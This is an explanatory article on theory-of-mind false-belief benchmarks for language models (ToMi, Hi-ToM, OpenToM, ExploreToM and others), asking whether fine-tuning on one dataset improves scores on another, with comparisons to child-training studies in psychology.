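# Training language models on one false-belief task and testing them on another

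## What are false-belief tasks, and what does it mean to train on one and test on another?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others, and to reason from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have it, and developmental psychologists soon devised tests of it for children. The best known is the false-belief task, a short story followed by a question whose right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes, not on what is true. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) reports that children start to pass these tasks at around age four.

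Researchers now give the same tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They have expanded a handful of children's stories into datasets with thousands of items, enough to train a model as well as test it. Training on a dataset usually raises the score on that dataset. It is much less clear whether it also raises the score on a different dataset, and what such a rise would mean. Most of the evidence comes from small models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not hold for the largest models.

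### One story, worked in full

Sally and Anne are in a room with a basket and a box. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Then Sally comes back.

The simplest kind of question is about reality, such as "Where is the marble now?" (in the box). A memory question is about an earlier state, such as "Where was the marble at the beginning?" (in the basket). Both can be answered without thinking about minds, by state tracking, which means keeping track of where people and objects are as a story unfolds.

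"Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question because it contains one mental state. Sally last saw the marble in the basket and missed the move, so the answer is the basket. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is a second-order question because it nests one mental state inside another. To answer it, the reader has to work out what Anne knows about what Sally saw. Anne knows that Sally was out of the room, so the answer is again the basket.

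This story alone is weak evidence, because a reader who always names the first container gets both belief questions right without considering Sally. The true-belief version serves as a control. In it, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so she thinks it is in the box, and naming the first container gives the wrong answer. A reader who always names the marble's current location passes the control but fails the original.

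In another version, the two belief questions have different answers. Sally goes out but looks through the window during the move, and Anne does not notice. Sally then has a true belief about where the marble is, but Anne wrongly thinks Sally doesn't know it was moved.

| Question | Sally is away | Sally stays and watches | Sally watches in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble now? (reality) | box | box | box |
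| Where was it at the beginning? (memory) | basket | basket | basket |
| Where does Sally think it is? (first-order) | basket | box | box |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? (second-order) | basket | box | basket |

Psychologists call this plot an unexpected transfer, because somebody moves an object without the main character knowing. The other classic plot is unexpected contents, where a container holds something surprising. The children's version is the Smarties task. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists both this task and the Sally-Anne test as models for many of the language-model benchmarks. In a version for language models, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside, reads the label, and so believes that the bag contains chocolate.

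Sam's false belief comes from a misleading label, while Sally's comes from missing an event. A procedure that looks up the last move a character witnessed gives the right answer for Sally, but it can't be applied to Sam's story, where nothing moves and nobody leaves the room. Two tasks can both be called "false belief" tasks and still require different steps.

### The seven datasets

Seven datasets matter for the transfer experiments. Four of them use the object-moving plot.

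ToMi, from 2019, is the oldest and simplest of these tasks. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel) describes a script that writes stories from templates and tracks every character's beliefs. The script discards stories until it has equal numbers of the three versions in the table above. Characters can only enter a room, leave it, or move an object to another container. A typical story has about nine lines, two or three people and two containers. All four kinds of question follow each story, and the answer to each question is a place.

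*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the same approach to more deeply nested beliefs. Each story has five people and five questions, from order zero (reality) to order four ("Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?"). The stories average 26 lines. In half of them, the characters also exchange messages after leaving the room, and these messages can be lies.

In one sample story from Hi-ToM, five people enter a workshop where a pear lies in a red chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves, then Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella, the last one there, puts it back in the red chest. Afterwards Aiden announces to everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer. Under Hi-ToM's rules, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. Charlotte left before Aiden, so she now thinks the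 pear is in the drawer. Isabella left after Aiden and still thinks it is in the red chest. Another rule is that speakers assume everyone trusts them, so Aiden thinks that Isabella thinks the pear is in the drawer. Each story comes with a list of these assumptions, which are specific to the benchmark, and even a reader with excellent social sense could get the answers wrong without them.

*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes starting situations from ToMi, gives the two characters preferences and personalities, and uses GPT-3.5 to write the story in more natural prose. One character is always the mover and the other the observer. In one example, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks Sam hates it. Amy is considerate, so she puts the duck in her own backpack, and Sam sees this without Amy knowing. Each story has 23 questions. Some are about location. Others also require social knowledge,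 such as whether the duck has become harder for Sam to get at. It has, because people do not go through other people's backpacks. The rest are about Sam's attitude to what Amy did.

ExploreToM generates its stories with a program too, but looks for difficult ones. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, defined a larger set of actions. Characters can also carry objects between rooms, change an object's state (salt an apple, say), chat, pass on news, spy on others or get distracted. Each action updates a record of who believes what, so the correct answers come from the program and not from a language model. The difficulty comes from A* search, a standard algorithm that keeps extending whichever partial solution has the lowest estimated cost. The cost of a partial story *s* is

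f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the accuracy of a chosen language model on questions about the story so far, and h(s) is small if random continuations tend to meet the user's requirements, such as the number of characters. Low cost therefore means a story that the model gets wrong and that can still turn into a usable item. The output is a bare list of events, the "raw" story. A language model can then rewrite it as flowing prose, the "infilled" story. The rewriting costs some precision: in the authors' check, a human reader agreed with the official answer on 99% of questions about raw stories and 89% about infilled ones.

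BigToM's stories also include an event that a person can miss, but they don't use the rooms and containers. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues wrote a causal template with slots for what a person wants, sees, believes and does, and had GPT-4 fill each slot with a sentence. In one item Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. The question may be what Noor believes, what Noor will do next, or what Noor must have believed, given what Noor did. Control items replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Every item is first-order and has two possible answers.

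FANToM consists of conversations, written by a language model, in which several people make small talk about topics such as pets or risk-taking. People join and leave along the way, so some miss part of what the others say. The questions go up to second order and come in six types, including requests to list everyone who knows a certain fact. The conversations are around 1,000 tokens (word pieces) long, compared with roughly 45 for a ToMi story.

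*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) is the least similar to the Sally-Anne task. It used two copies of a language model to play characters with different goals and personalities, and told each copy to write down a private thought before it spoke. The other copy never saw these thoughts, which became the answer key for questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, at first and second order. A false belief arises when one character misjudges another, for instance by thinking a frustrated person is relieved. The wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation.

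The table puts the seven side by side. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, supply several of the sizes.

| Dataset | Who or what writes the items | Format | Orders | Answer | Size | Object-moving plot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | script | template story | reality, memory, 1–2 | name of a place | 5,994 test questions | yes |
| Hi-ToM | script | template story, some with messages | 0–4 | one of 15 options | 600 questions | yes |
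| OpenToM | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from ToMi situations | narrative | 1–2 | one of 2 or 3 options | 16,008 questions | yes |
| ExploreToM | program and search, optional rewriting by a model | template story or narrative | reality, memory, 1–2 | yes/no, or name of an object or place | 13,309 questions in the released sample | yes, among other plots |
| BigToM | GPT-4, filling a template | short narrative | 1 | one of 2 options | 5,000 items | partly: something changes unseen |
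| FANToM | language model | conversation | 1–2 | options, free text or a list | 256 conversations | no: people miss part of a talk |
| ToMATO | two role-playing models | conversation | 1–2 | one of 4 options | about 5,400 questions | no: thoughts stay private |

The last column matters most for judging how different two tasks are. When a model is trained on Hi-ToM and tested on ToMi, the stories are shorter, with fewer people and a different answer format, but "find the last move this person saw" still works well for most of the questions. If the model is tested on ToMATO instead, there are no rooms or containers, and often no beliefs about objects.

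Even the conversational datasets may be more similar to the others than they look. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the benchmarks repeatedly require the same state tracking. They defined seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell), had a language model translate each item into those actions, and used an ordinary program to work out who had seen and heard what. Given the program's record, GPT-4o improved from 45.3% to about 80% on FANToM. This is strong evidence that much of FANToM's difficulty lies in state tracking, though not all of it. Of 40 remaining failures they examined on two other benchmarks, 27 were errors in reasoning from a correct record.

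### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a story and a question, and training adjusts its parameters to make the supplied correct answer a more probable continuation. In most of the experiments here, that answer is a word or short phrase such as "blue crate", with no explanation of how to reach it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses instead of learning to copy supplied text, and a simple rule checks whether the final answer is correct. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used a typical setup. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. A response gained 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong one. It gained 2 more if the answer was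 also correct, and lost 2 if either the answer or the format was wrong. The total was therefore 3 for a correct answer in the right format, −1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −3 for any response in the wrong format.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares the 16 responses with each other. In its simplest form each response gets the score

advantage = own reward − average reward of the group

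and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and the other 12 are tidy but wrong. The average is (4 × 3 − 12 × 1) / 16 = 0, so each correct response has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one −1. Later in training perhaps 12 are correct. The average is then 2, a correct response has an advantage of only 1, and a wrong one has −3. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. So the model has to stumble on the right answer at least occasionally before this method can reinforce it.

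The rule checks that the reasoning appears between its tags, but not its content, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model carefully worked out who saw what or just guessed.

### The transfer test

The basic design is to measure the model on the target dataset, train it on the source dataset, and then measure it on the target again.

transfer = target score after training − target score before training

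A positive number means that training on one dataset helped on the other, a negative one that it hurt.

Lu and colleagues' experiment shows that what a test measures depends on how its questions differ from the training data. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3,200 training items were 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions of orders zero to three and 1,200 ExploreToM questions. They left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because the answers were badly skewed. They tested the models on five sets. The raw ExploreToM stories are in-distribution, made the same way as the training items. The fourth-order Hi-ToM questions are out-of-distribution only in depth, and the infilled ExploreToM stories only in wording. The original Hi-ToM mixes the trained orders with the untrained fourth. Only ToMi is a separate dataset, and it still shares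 the plot of both training sources. Before training, the five models scored between 29% and 55% on ToMi.

Sclar and colleagues tested on a wider range of datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 79,700 ExploreToM items and tested it on five other datasets. Before fine-tuning, its scores included 75% on BigToM, 68% on ToMi, 30% on Hi-ToM and 0.3% on FANToM, so it had much more room to improve on some datasets than on others.

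The "before" score varies between studies. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a Hi-ToM score of 41.4% for the same Llama model, an 11-point difference without any training. Many effects that people would call transfer are no larger than that, so the scores being compared before and after training should come from the same study.

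### How the strongest models score without special training

The best models now handle simple false-belief stories well. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a container task, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made frequent errors. Yi and colleagues left ToMi and BigToM out of their tests because earlier work had found that models score close to the maximum on such datasets when they reason step by step before answering.

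On Hi-ToM, You and colleagues measured 80.3% for GPT-6 Sol, 79.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 70.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in October 2026, again with step-by-step reasoning. The top scores are probably closer to the highest achievable score than they look. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, in two prompt styles, and You and colleagues found that for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. A model that gives both copies the same answer can therefore score at most 88.5% overall.

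FANToM looks much harder. Yi and colleagues report scores of 40.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45.3% for GPT-4o, compared with 87.5% for people. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, so the best current models would likely score higher.

Models also still struggle with deeply nested beliefs. You et al. built a new test, HopToM, in which every layer of a question depends on a different event. When GPT-6 Sol answered directly, its accuracy fell from 92.0% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. With extended reasoning, the four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions. People also struggled, answering a third of the questions correctly in a small pilot where they could not reread the stories.

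So a frontier model does not need special training to pass the Sally-Anne task. The transfer experiments instead test what a model learns from false-belief stories when it starts out bad at them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored about 41% on Hi-ToM in Saxena and colleagues' tests, which leaves plenty of room for training to improve their scores.

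## What could a gain, or no gain, on the second task mean?

Suppose researchers train a model on one false-belief dataset and its score on another rises by 20 points. The model may have become better at reasoning about beliefs, but at least four other things could have caused the same gain, and some of them could just as easily have caused a loss.

### How one shortcut can raise a score or lower it

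A source dataset might contain Sally-Anne stories with one move per story and only first-order questions. Sally misses the move in 90% of the stories and watches it in the other 10%. A model trained on these stories could learn to work out what Sally saw. It could also learn the shortcut "name the container the object started in", which is wrong only when she watches the move. A model that learns only this shortcut scores 90% on the source dataset.

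The researchers then test it on two target datasets with a different mix of stories. Before training, the model scored 50% on both.

| | Stories where Sally misses the move | Score before | Score after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 85% | 50% | 85% | +35 |
| Target B | 30% | 50% | 30% | −20 |

If the shortcut is right on a share *a* of the target items, and the model's earlier score was *b*, then

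transfer = a − b

A model might also use the shortcut on only a share *p* of the items and answer the rest as before. If those items are no easier or harder than the others, the transfer is p(a − b), so using the shortcut half the time gives +17.5 points on Target A and −10 on Target B. The sign depends only on whether the shortcut is more accurate than the model was before. A stronger model that began at 90% on Target A would lose 5 points there after learning the same thing. None of this arithmetic involves beliefs, so the sign of the transfer alone is no evidence about them.

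Separate scores for each type of story are more informative than the overall score. On Target A, the model with the shortcut is right on every story where Sally misses the move and wrong on every story where she watches it. A model that tracks beliefs and is right 85% of the time should make some mistakes on both types.

### What a gain could mean

A gain on the second task is interesting because it could come from a shared mechanism, one internal procedure for tracking beliefs that the model uses on both datasets. If training improved that procedure, the model should do better wherever beliefs matter, even in a different plot. A model that got better at Sally's marble should also get better at Sam's mislabelled popcorn bag, where nothing moves. It should improve on true beliefs as well as false ones, and more on belief questions than on reality questions. Training on the second task should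 also help on the first. The model's answer should change when the story is rewritten to change what a character believes, for example by letting Sally watch through the window.

Better state tracking would produce many of the same gains. If that is the cause, reality and memory questions should improve along with belief questions, and training on stories about moving objects, with no belief questions, should give much of the same benefit. Another test would be to give the trained and untrained models a record of who had seen and heard what, as a program did in the experiment by Yi and colleagues. If training improved only state tracking, the two models should then do about equally well. State tracking is hard to separate from belief tracking, though, because a list of what each character last saw is most of what a model needs to answer a first-order question about a moved object.

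If a gain comes from a shortcut that works on both datasets, the model should improve on items where the shortcut gives the right answer and get worse on the others. A counterfactual rewrite that flips the right answer should reveal the shortcut, because the model's answer will stay the same. This explanation is most plausible when the two datasets are closely related, like ToMi and OpenToM.

The model may also have learned only what form the answer should take. A correct answer written as a paragraph gets no credit if the scoring program accepts only "basket". In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) put the same 400 questions about everyday social situations to older OpenAI models in different ways. text-davinci-003 scored 55% when the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer, 60% when it picked a letter, and 68% when it reasoned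 step by step first. GPT-4 scored 79% when it picked a letter but 72% when it reasoned first. These differences, which involved no training, are as large as many transfer effects.

If a gain comes from learning the answer format, it should appear early in training and extend to reality and memory questions. A few examples in the prompt should produce a similar gain, as should training on unrelated questions with the same kind of answer. That training also gives a rough estimate of the format's effect. If training on ordinary reading questions raises the score on the second task by 12 points, and training on false-belief stories raises it by 20, only about 8 points could come from anything specific to the stories.

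Elicitation is a different kind of explanation because it concerns where an ability came from, not what the ability is. Training might bring out a belief-tracking procedure that the model had already learned from human text, in which case elicitation and a shared mechanism are both true. The signs of elicitation are that a better prompt reaches the same score without training, that a few training examples work nearly as well as thousands, and that the untrained model sometimes answers correctly. A model that is right in 5 of 16 attempts may only need to become more consistent. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards always relies on some early successes like these.

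### What no gain, or a loss, could mean

A flat or falling score is just as ambiguous.

| Explanation | What happened | What else should be observed |
|---|---|---|
| No general skill | The model learned something that works only on the source | The source score rises and the target score does not, although training on the target itself would raise it |
| Format mismatch | The model answers "blue crate" where the target wants a letter | Many rejected answers have the right content; reality questions suffer too; more lenient scoring restores the score |
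| Ceiling | The model was already close to the highest achievable score | Weaker models still gain, and so does the same model on harder items |
| Conflicting shortcut | The model learned a rule that fits the source and not the target | Losses fall on the items where the rule is wrong, often to below the level of guessing |
| Damage to general ability | Training overwrote other skills | Scores also fall on unrelated tests, such as arithmetic |

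A format mismatch can look like a complete lack of ability. Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on 100 two-option questions about the social behaviour of animated shapes. The model j2-grande scored 75%, and the related model j2-grande-instruct scored 6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so j2-grande-instruct probably scored so low more because its answers were in an unusable form than because it reasoned badly.

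You can only recognise a ceiling effect if you know the highest possible score, which may be below 100%. On Hi-ToM, contradictions in the answer key limit a consistent model to 88.5%, so one that starts at 85% can gain at most 3.5 points.

An average can also stay flat while the model's behaviour changes a lot. For example, a target task might have equal numbers of the three Sally stories from the previous section: she is away, she stays and watches, or she watches in secret. Always naming the first container would be right for one third of the questions about what Sally thinks and two thirds of those about what Anne thinks Sally thinks. A model that began at 50% on both and learned this shortcut would lose about 17 points on first-order questions and gain about 17 on second-order ones, so the overall transfer would be zero. A real improvement in belief tracking could be cancelled out in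 the same way if training also made the model worse at following the answer format.

### Psychologists met this problem first

In the 1990s, psychologists began training children on false-belief tasks and had to decide what a pass after training meant. Swettenham (1990), in *The Autistic Child's Theory of Mind*, described two possibilities that apply in almost the same terms to models. A child might learn the concept of false belief, or an algorithm that gives the right answer without it, such as "choose the container where the ball is not". If the child learned the concept, he argued, training had probably "linked up" the necessary mental machinery that was already there, which is close to what researchers now call elicitation.

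The experiment had 24 children, of whom eight were autistic, eight had Down's syndrome and eight were typically developing. The typically developing children were three years old. The others were mostly much older, but Swettenham matched all three groups on verbal mental age, at a little under four years. Every child had failed five false-belief tests but passed the control questions. Over four days, each child played a computer version of the Sally-Anne story 48 times. The characters explained the reasoning as the story went along. After hiding the ball, Sally said where she thought it was, and after moving it, Anne pointed out that Sally had not seen her do so.

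Swettenham then repeated the five tests. Two used the trained story, one on the computer without the explanations and one with dolls. The other three had new plots. In the Smarties test, a sweet packet contained a pencil. In another test, a cornflakes packet held an orange and a milk carton held water. In the last test, pictures showed a boy who thought it was sunny when it was raining, and the child had to say whether the boy would put on a T-shirt or a raincoat.

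| Group (8 children each) | Average correct during training, of 48 | Passed both tests with the trained story | Passed at least one test with a new plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 32.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Down's syndrome | 19.8 | 6 | 5 |
| Typically developing | 33.1 | 8 | 5 |

The autistic children learned the trained story about as well as the typically developing children and much better than those with Down's syndrome, but no autistic child passed a test with a new plot. A high score on the source task therefore did not guarantee transfer, although faster learners in the other two groups did transfer more. Three months later, four of the seven autistic children whom Swettenham could retest still passed the doll version. They also recited lines from the training program without being asked.

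He concluded that these children had learned an algorithm. Some of the alternatives in the table of null results fit badly here. There was no ceiling effect, because all the children had failed these tests beforehand. The format probably wasn't the problem either, because they had answered the control questions in the same tests correctly. They may have learned something true but narrow about beliefs, such as that people look for a thing where they left it, which wouldn't help with a mislabelled packet. But the Tom test states the false belief outright, so a child who understood that people act on what they think, even when it is wrong, should have passed it.

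The algorithm remains unknown. Swettenham included games in which the character's belief was true, to detect anyone using the rule "choose the container where the ball is not". All the children passed these games, so they either used a more complicated rule or could tell the two kinds of game apart. The groups were small. No comparison group received other training, so practice with the tests may explain some of the successes on new plots.

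*Can we teach children with autism to understand emotions, belief, or pretence?* (Hadwin, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 1996) found a similar limit. The researchers taught each autistic child about one of these three kinds of mental state. The children learned to pass tasks on emotion and belief, and two months later they still passed with unfamiliar materials if the task had the same structure. They did not improve on the mental states they hadn't been taught. Like Swettenham, the researchers suspected that the children were using rules.

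The larger body of evidence is more mixed. *Interventions based on the Theory of Mind cognitive model* (Fletcher-Watson, McConnell and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 22 randomised trials with 695 autistic participants. Most taught supposed building blocks of theory of mind, such as recognising emotions or sharing attention with another person. Only four trials reported results on theory of mind itself. Two found some benefit, one found none, and in one the trained group had got worse by the follow-up.

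In the trials on shared attention, the result depended on the test. Training led by a therapist increased shared attention during play with an adult (two studies, 88 children), but three studies with 92 children found no clear effect on a standardised test. Fletcher-Watson and colleagues concluded that people can learn the skills but that there is little evidence that the skills last or carry over to new settings. They rated the evidence as low or very low in quality, so it is far from proof that the skills don't generalise. A newer meta-analysis, *Advancing Future Social Capabilities*, pooled 11 trials with autistic children and adolescents and found an average improvement in theory of mind of 0.41 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, 0.02 to 0.79, ranges from almost no effect to a large one.

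### Evidence that training can generalise

Slaughter and Gopnik (1996), in *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, report some of the best evidence for something like a shared mechanism. They gave two weeks of tasks with feedback to three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test. One group practised on beliefs, and another only on desires and perception. A control group practised number conservation, the principle that spreading out a row of objects does not change how many there are. Both groups trained on mental states then did better on false belief than the control group. A second study replicated the result with a wider variety of tests.

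The group that trained on desires and perception cannot have improved by memorising a rule for false-belief stories, and the control group makes general practice an unlikely explanation. Slaughter and Gopnik took the result as a sign that children's ideas about the mind form a connected theory, in which improving one concept improves related ones. Learning about perception also includes learning that people do not know what they have not seen, which is one step in solving the Sally-Anne task. A more modest reading is therefore that the two tasks may share that step without relying on a single mechanism.

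*Training Children's Theory-of-Mind* (Hofmann, Doan and colleagues, 2016) combined 45 controlled studies with 1,529 children, whose average age was just over five. Trained children scored on average 0.75 standard deviations higher than control children (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.89). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained child did better than about 77% of the control children. Effects were larger in studies with longer sessions. The average covers many kinds of test, so it does not show how different a task could be from the training before children could no longer apply what they had learned.

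Even in people, studies using the same two tasks disagree about whether training on one improves the other. Several research groups have trained adults with stories and conversations about mental states, then tested them on both stories and silent animations in which moving shapes seem to have intentions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success* (Roheger, Hranovska and colleagues, 2022) lists two such experiments with people of around 70. Training improved performance on stories but not on animations in Cavallini and colleagues' experiment, which had 63 participants, and improved both in Rosi and colleagues' experiment, which had 168. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reports that a version of Cavallini's training adapted for college students with hearing loss also improved both, while a control group that discussed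 physical events did not improve. Two of the three experiments, including the larger one with older adults, therefore found gains on animations, which suggests that some transfer is real.

The rival explanations are harder to rule out for language models than for children. Swettenham's children saw one story 48 times, with explanations. The Llama model that Sclar and colleagues trained received 79,700 items, which gave it far more opportunity to pick up a dataset artefact. A model's pretraining text may also have included the classic tests. For such reasons, Shapira and colleagues warn that success on a test designed for people does not straightforwardly mean the same thing in a model.

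### Training on the grammar of "she thinks that ..."

One line of research gives training on the language of belief instead of on belief tasks. In "she thinks that the marble is in the basket", the part after "thinks" is a sentential complement, a whole sentence inside another one. The inner sentence can be false while the full sentence is true, and some psychologists believe that mastering this grammar helps children understand false beliefs.

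Hale and Tager-Flusberg tested the idea in 2003 with 60 children of about four, in an experiment that Roheger and colleagues summarise. One group trained on false-belief stories, one on sentential complements, and one on relative clauses ("the boy who ..."). The false-belief and complement groups both improved on false belief, but only the complement group improved on complements. If both tasks relied on exactly the same skill, training should have worked in both directions. The one-way result makes more sense if learning complements helps with false-belief tasks, but children can also get better at those tasks without mastering complements.

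*The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) reports a compatible result. Three-year-olds improved on false-belief tasks after three sessions of practising complements without deceptive objects. They also improved after talking with an adult about deceptive objects from different perspectives, without any words for mental states. Seeing the objects without any talk did not help, so familiarity with them was not enough.

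Zgreabăn (2024), in *The Alignment Formula*, tried something similar with people and language models, using a new set of false-belief stories. The questions contained sentential complements, certain pronouns, or neither. The 79 human participants answered correctly about 70% of the time, and complements and first-person pronouns seemed to help them. The models reached at most about 50%, and the same wording did not help them.

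Zgreabăn also fine-tuned models on questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2 that GPT-4 had rewritten to include the constructions. The models improved at ordinary reading comprehension but not at theory of mind. On the false-belief stories, fine-tuning made more difference to the control questions, which had none of the special wording, than to the other questions. One would expect this if training improved general question answering and nothing specific to beliefs.

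The result applies only to models that answer by copying a phrase from the passage, and current chatbots are much more capable. The training questions were also about ordinary passages, so the models practised the grammar of belief without any stories in which a belief turned out to be false. The children who practised complements had no false-belief stories either, and they improved. But they were three or four years old, about the age when children start to pass these tests anyway, and a little practice may have been enough to bring out an ability that was already forming.

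## Does supervised fine-tuning on one dataset help on another?

Fine-tuning on one dataset often helps on another if both contain the same kind of story, but much less otherwise. Few experiments test this directly. The two largest used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and an older one used a version of GPT-3.

### Altered versions of ToMi

The older experiment was a side comparison in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The paper mainly presents a program that records each character's beliefs and passes a language model only the sentences it needs. To compare this with ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained GPT-3 Curie, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time, on 6,000 ToMi examples. Its average score on ToMi rose from about 47% to 98.5%.

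They then wrote new stories with the same actions and wording as ToMi but different plots. In one set, two people go through a false-belief episode in one room, then a second episode with a new object in another room. In another set, one of three people leaves before the object moves, a second leaves after the first move, and the third then moves it again alone. In the final set, the object passes through four containers, and the second person arrives only after the first move.

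| Altered stories | Curie before | Curie after | Transfer | Score for always naming the story's first container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, second-order questions | 37% | 51% | +14 | 50% |
| Three people, second-order questions | 39% | 68% | +29 | 67% |
| Three people, third-order questions | 28% | 76% | +48 | 75% |
| Four containers, first- and second-order questions | 57% | 32% | −25 | 0% |

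Sclar and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model had overfitted to ToMi's story structures, meaning it had learned patterns that hold only in those stories. The fall from 98.5% supports this conclusion, but the model still did better than Curie without fine-tuning on three of the four rows.

The last column makes those improvements less impressive. Its scores follow from the stories' plots. In the three-person stories, for example, answering with the first container is right for four of the six second-order questions. The fine-tuned Curie scored within one point of that simple rule on every row where it improved. This could be a coincidence, since we can't tell from averages which questions a model got right. Curie also can't have used the rule everywhere, because it got 95% of ToMi's first-order true-belief questions right, where the rule fails, and scored 32% on the four-container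 stories, where the rule would score zero. Still, the rule probably explains much of the gain.

With the belief-recording program and no fine-tuning, Curie scored 84% on the two-room stories, 81% on the three-person stories (second-order questions) and 73% on the four-container stories, so the new plots were not simply too hard for it.

Another test kept ToMi's plots but changed the wording, for example from "exited the bedroom" to "tiptoed from the bedroom". The fine-tuned Curie lost about 40 points on false-belief questions and did about as well as before on the others. This would happen if it had learned to react to the word "exited", because it would miss the reworded departures and treat absent people as present, which gives wrong answers only when a belief is false. Textual Time Travel, an older network designed for these tasks, had scored 92.3% on ToMi but lost 54 points on the reworded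 stories, and its score fell on every type of question.

### Training and testing on the same dataset

The original FANToM and OpenToM papers each fine-tune a model, but neither tests it on another dataset. Their results still help us judge the transfer experiments because they indicate roughly how much a small model can gain from direct training.

In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, on some conversation topics and tested it on others. Its score on multiple-choice belief questions rose from 30.5% to 93.4%, close to the human score of 93.8%. A stricter measure gives credit only when a model correctly answers five types of question about the same piece of information. On that measure, the model rose from 0.1% to 53.7%, while people scored 87.5%. Most models without this fine-tuning score close to zero on the stricter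 measure, even if they do reasonably well on single questions. Mistral Instruct 7B, for example, scored 70.4 on yes/no questions about who had heard something but 0.1% on the stricter measure.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on OpenToM. They report F1 averaged over the possible answers. For each answer, F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model gives that answer wrongly or fails to give it when it is correct.

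| First-order question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Does the character think the object is still in its original place? | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Where exactly does the character think it is? | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Has the object become harder to get at, or a container fuller? | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| How does the observer feel about the move? (one score for all attitude questions) | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The score on one location question became nearly perfect, while the score on the other hardly moved. A model that kept track of where a character thinks the object is could answer both, so the pattern suggests that the model learned to handle particular types of question rather than learning one general way of working out what a character believes. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because random guessing gets 0.49 on the first question and 0.00 on the second.

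### Training on ExploreToM

ExploreToM is the most ambitious attempt to get around the narrowness of ToMi. A language model first suggests a setting, with names, a room, an object, containers and topics of conversation that plausibly belong together. From then on, a program decides what happens and keeps three records: the actual state of the world *w*, what each person believes about it *b*₁, and what each person thinks each other person believes *b*₂. Every action is a function that updates all three:

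action(w, b₁, b₂) = (w′, b₁′, b₂′)

Suppose Beth leaves the kitchen, which the program allows only if she is there. In *w*, Beth is no longer in the kitchen. In *b*₁, everyone in the kitchen believes she has left, while people elsewhere still believe she is there. In *b*₂, the people in the kitchen know that the others in the room saw her go, and they assume that anyone outside still thinks she is there. People outside assume nothing has happened.

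The program makes each question by filling in a template, then looks up the answer. It finds the answer to "In which container will Anne search for the apple?" in *b*₁ and the answer to "In which container does Beth think that Anne will search for the apple?" in *b*₂.

For their 79,700 training items, Sclar and colleagues used both raw and infilled stories. These had two to four people and two to four important actions, and nobody watched in secret or got distracted. Training updated all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but taught it only to produce the short answers. The resulting model also did well on longer ExploreToM stories with more people than it had seen in training. These are the results on the other datasets:

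| Target dataset | Before | After | Transfer | What it has in common with the training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% | +27 | every action, and similar questions |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% | +29 | moved objects and messages, but with deeper nesting |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% | +6 | changes that a person may miss, in everyday plots |
| OpenToM (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | +0.07 | moved objects, but also attitudes and social knowledge |
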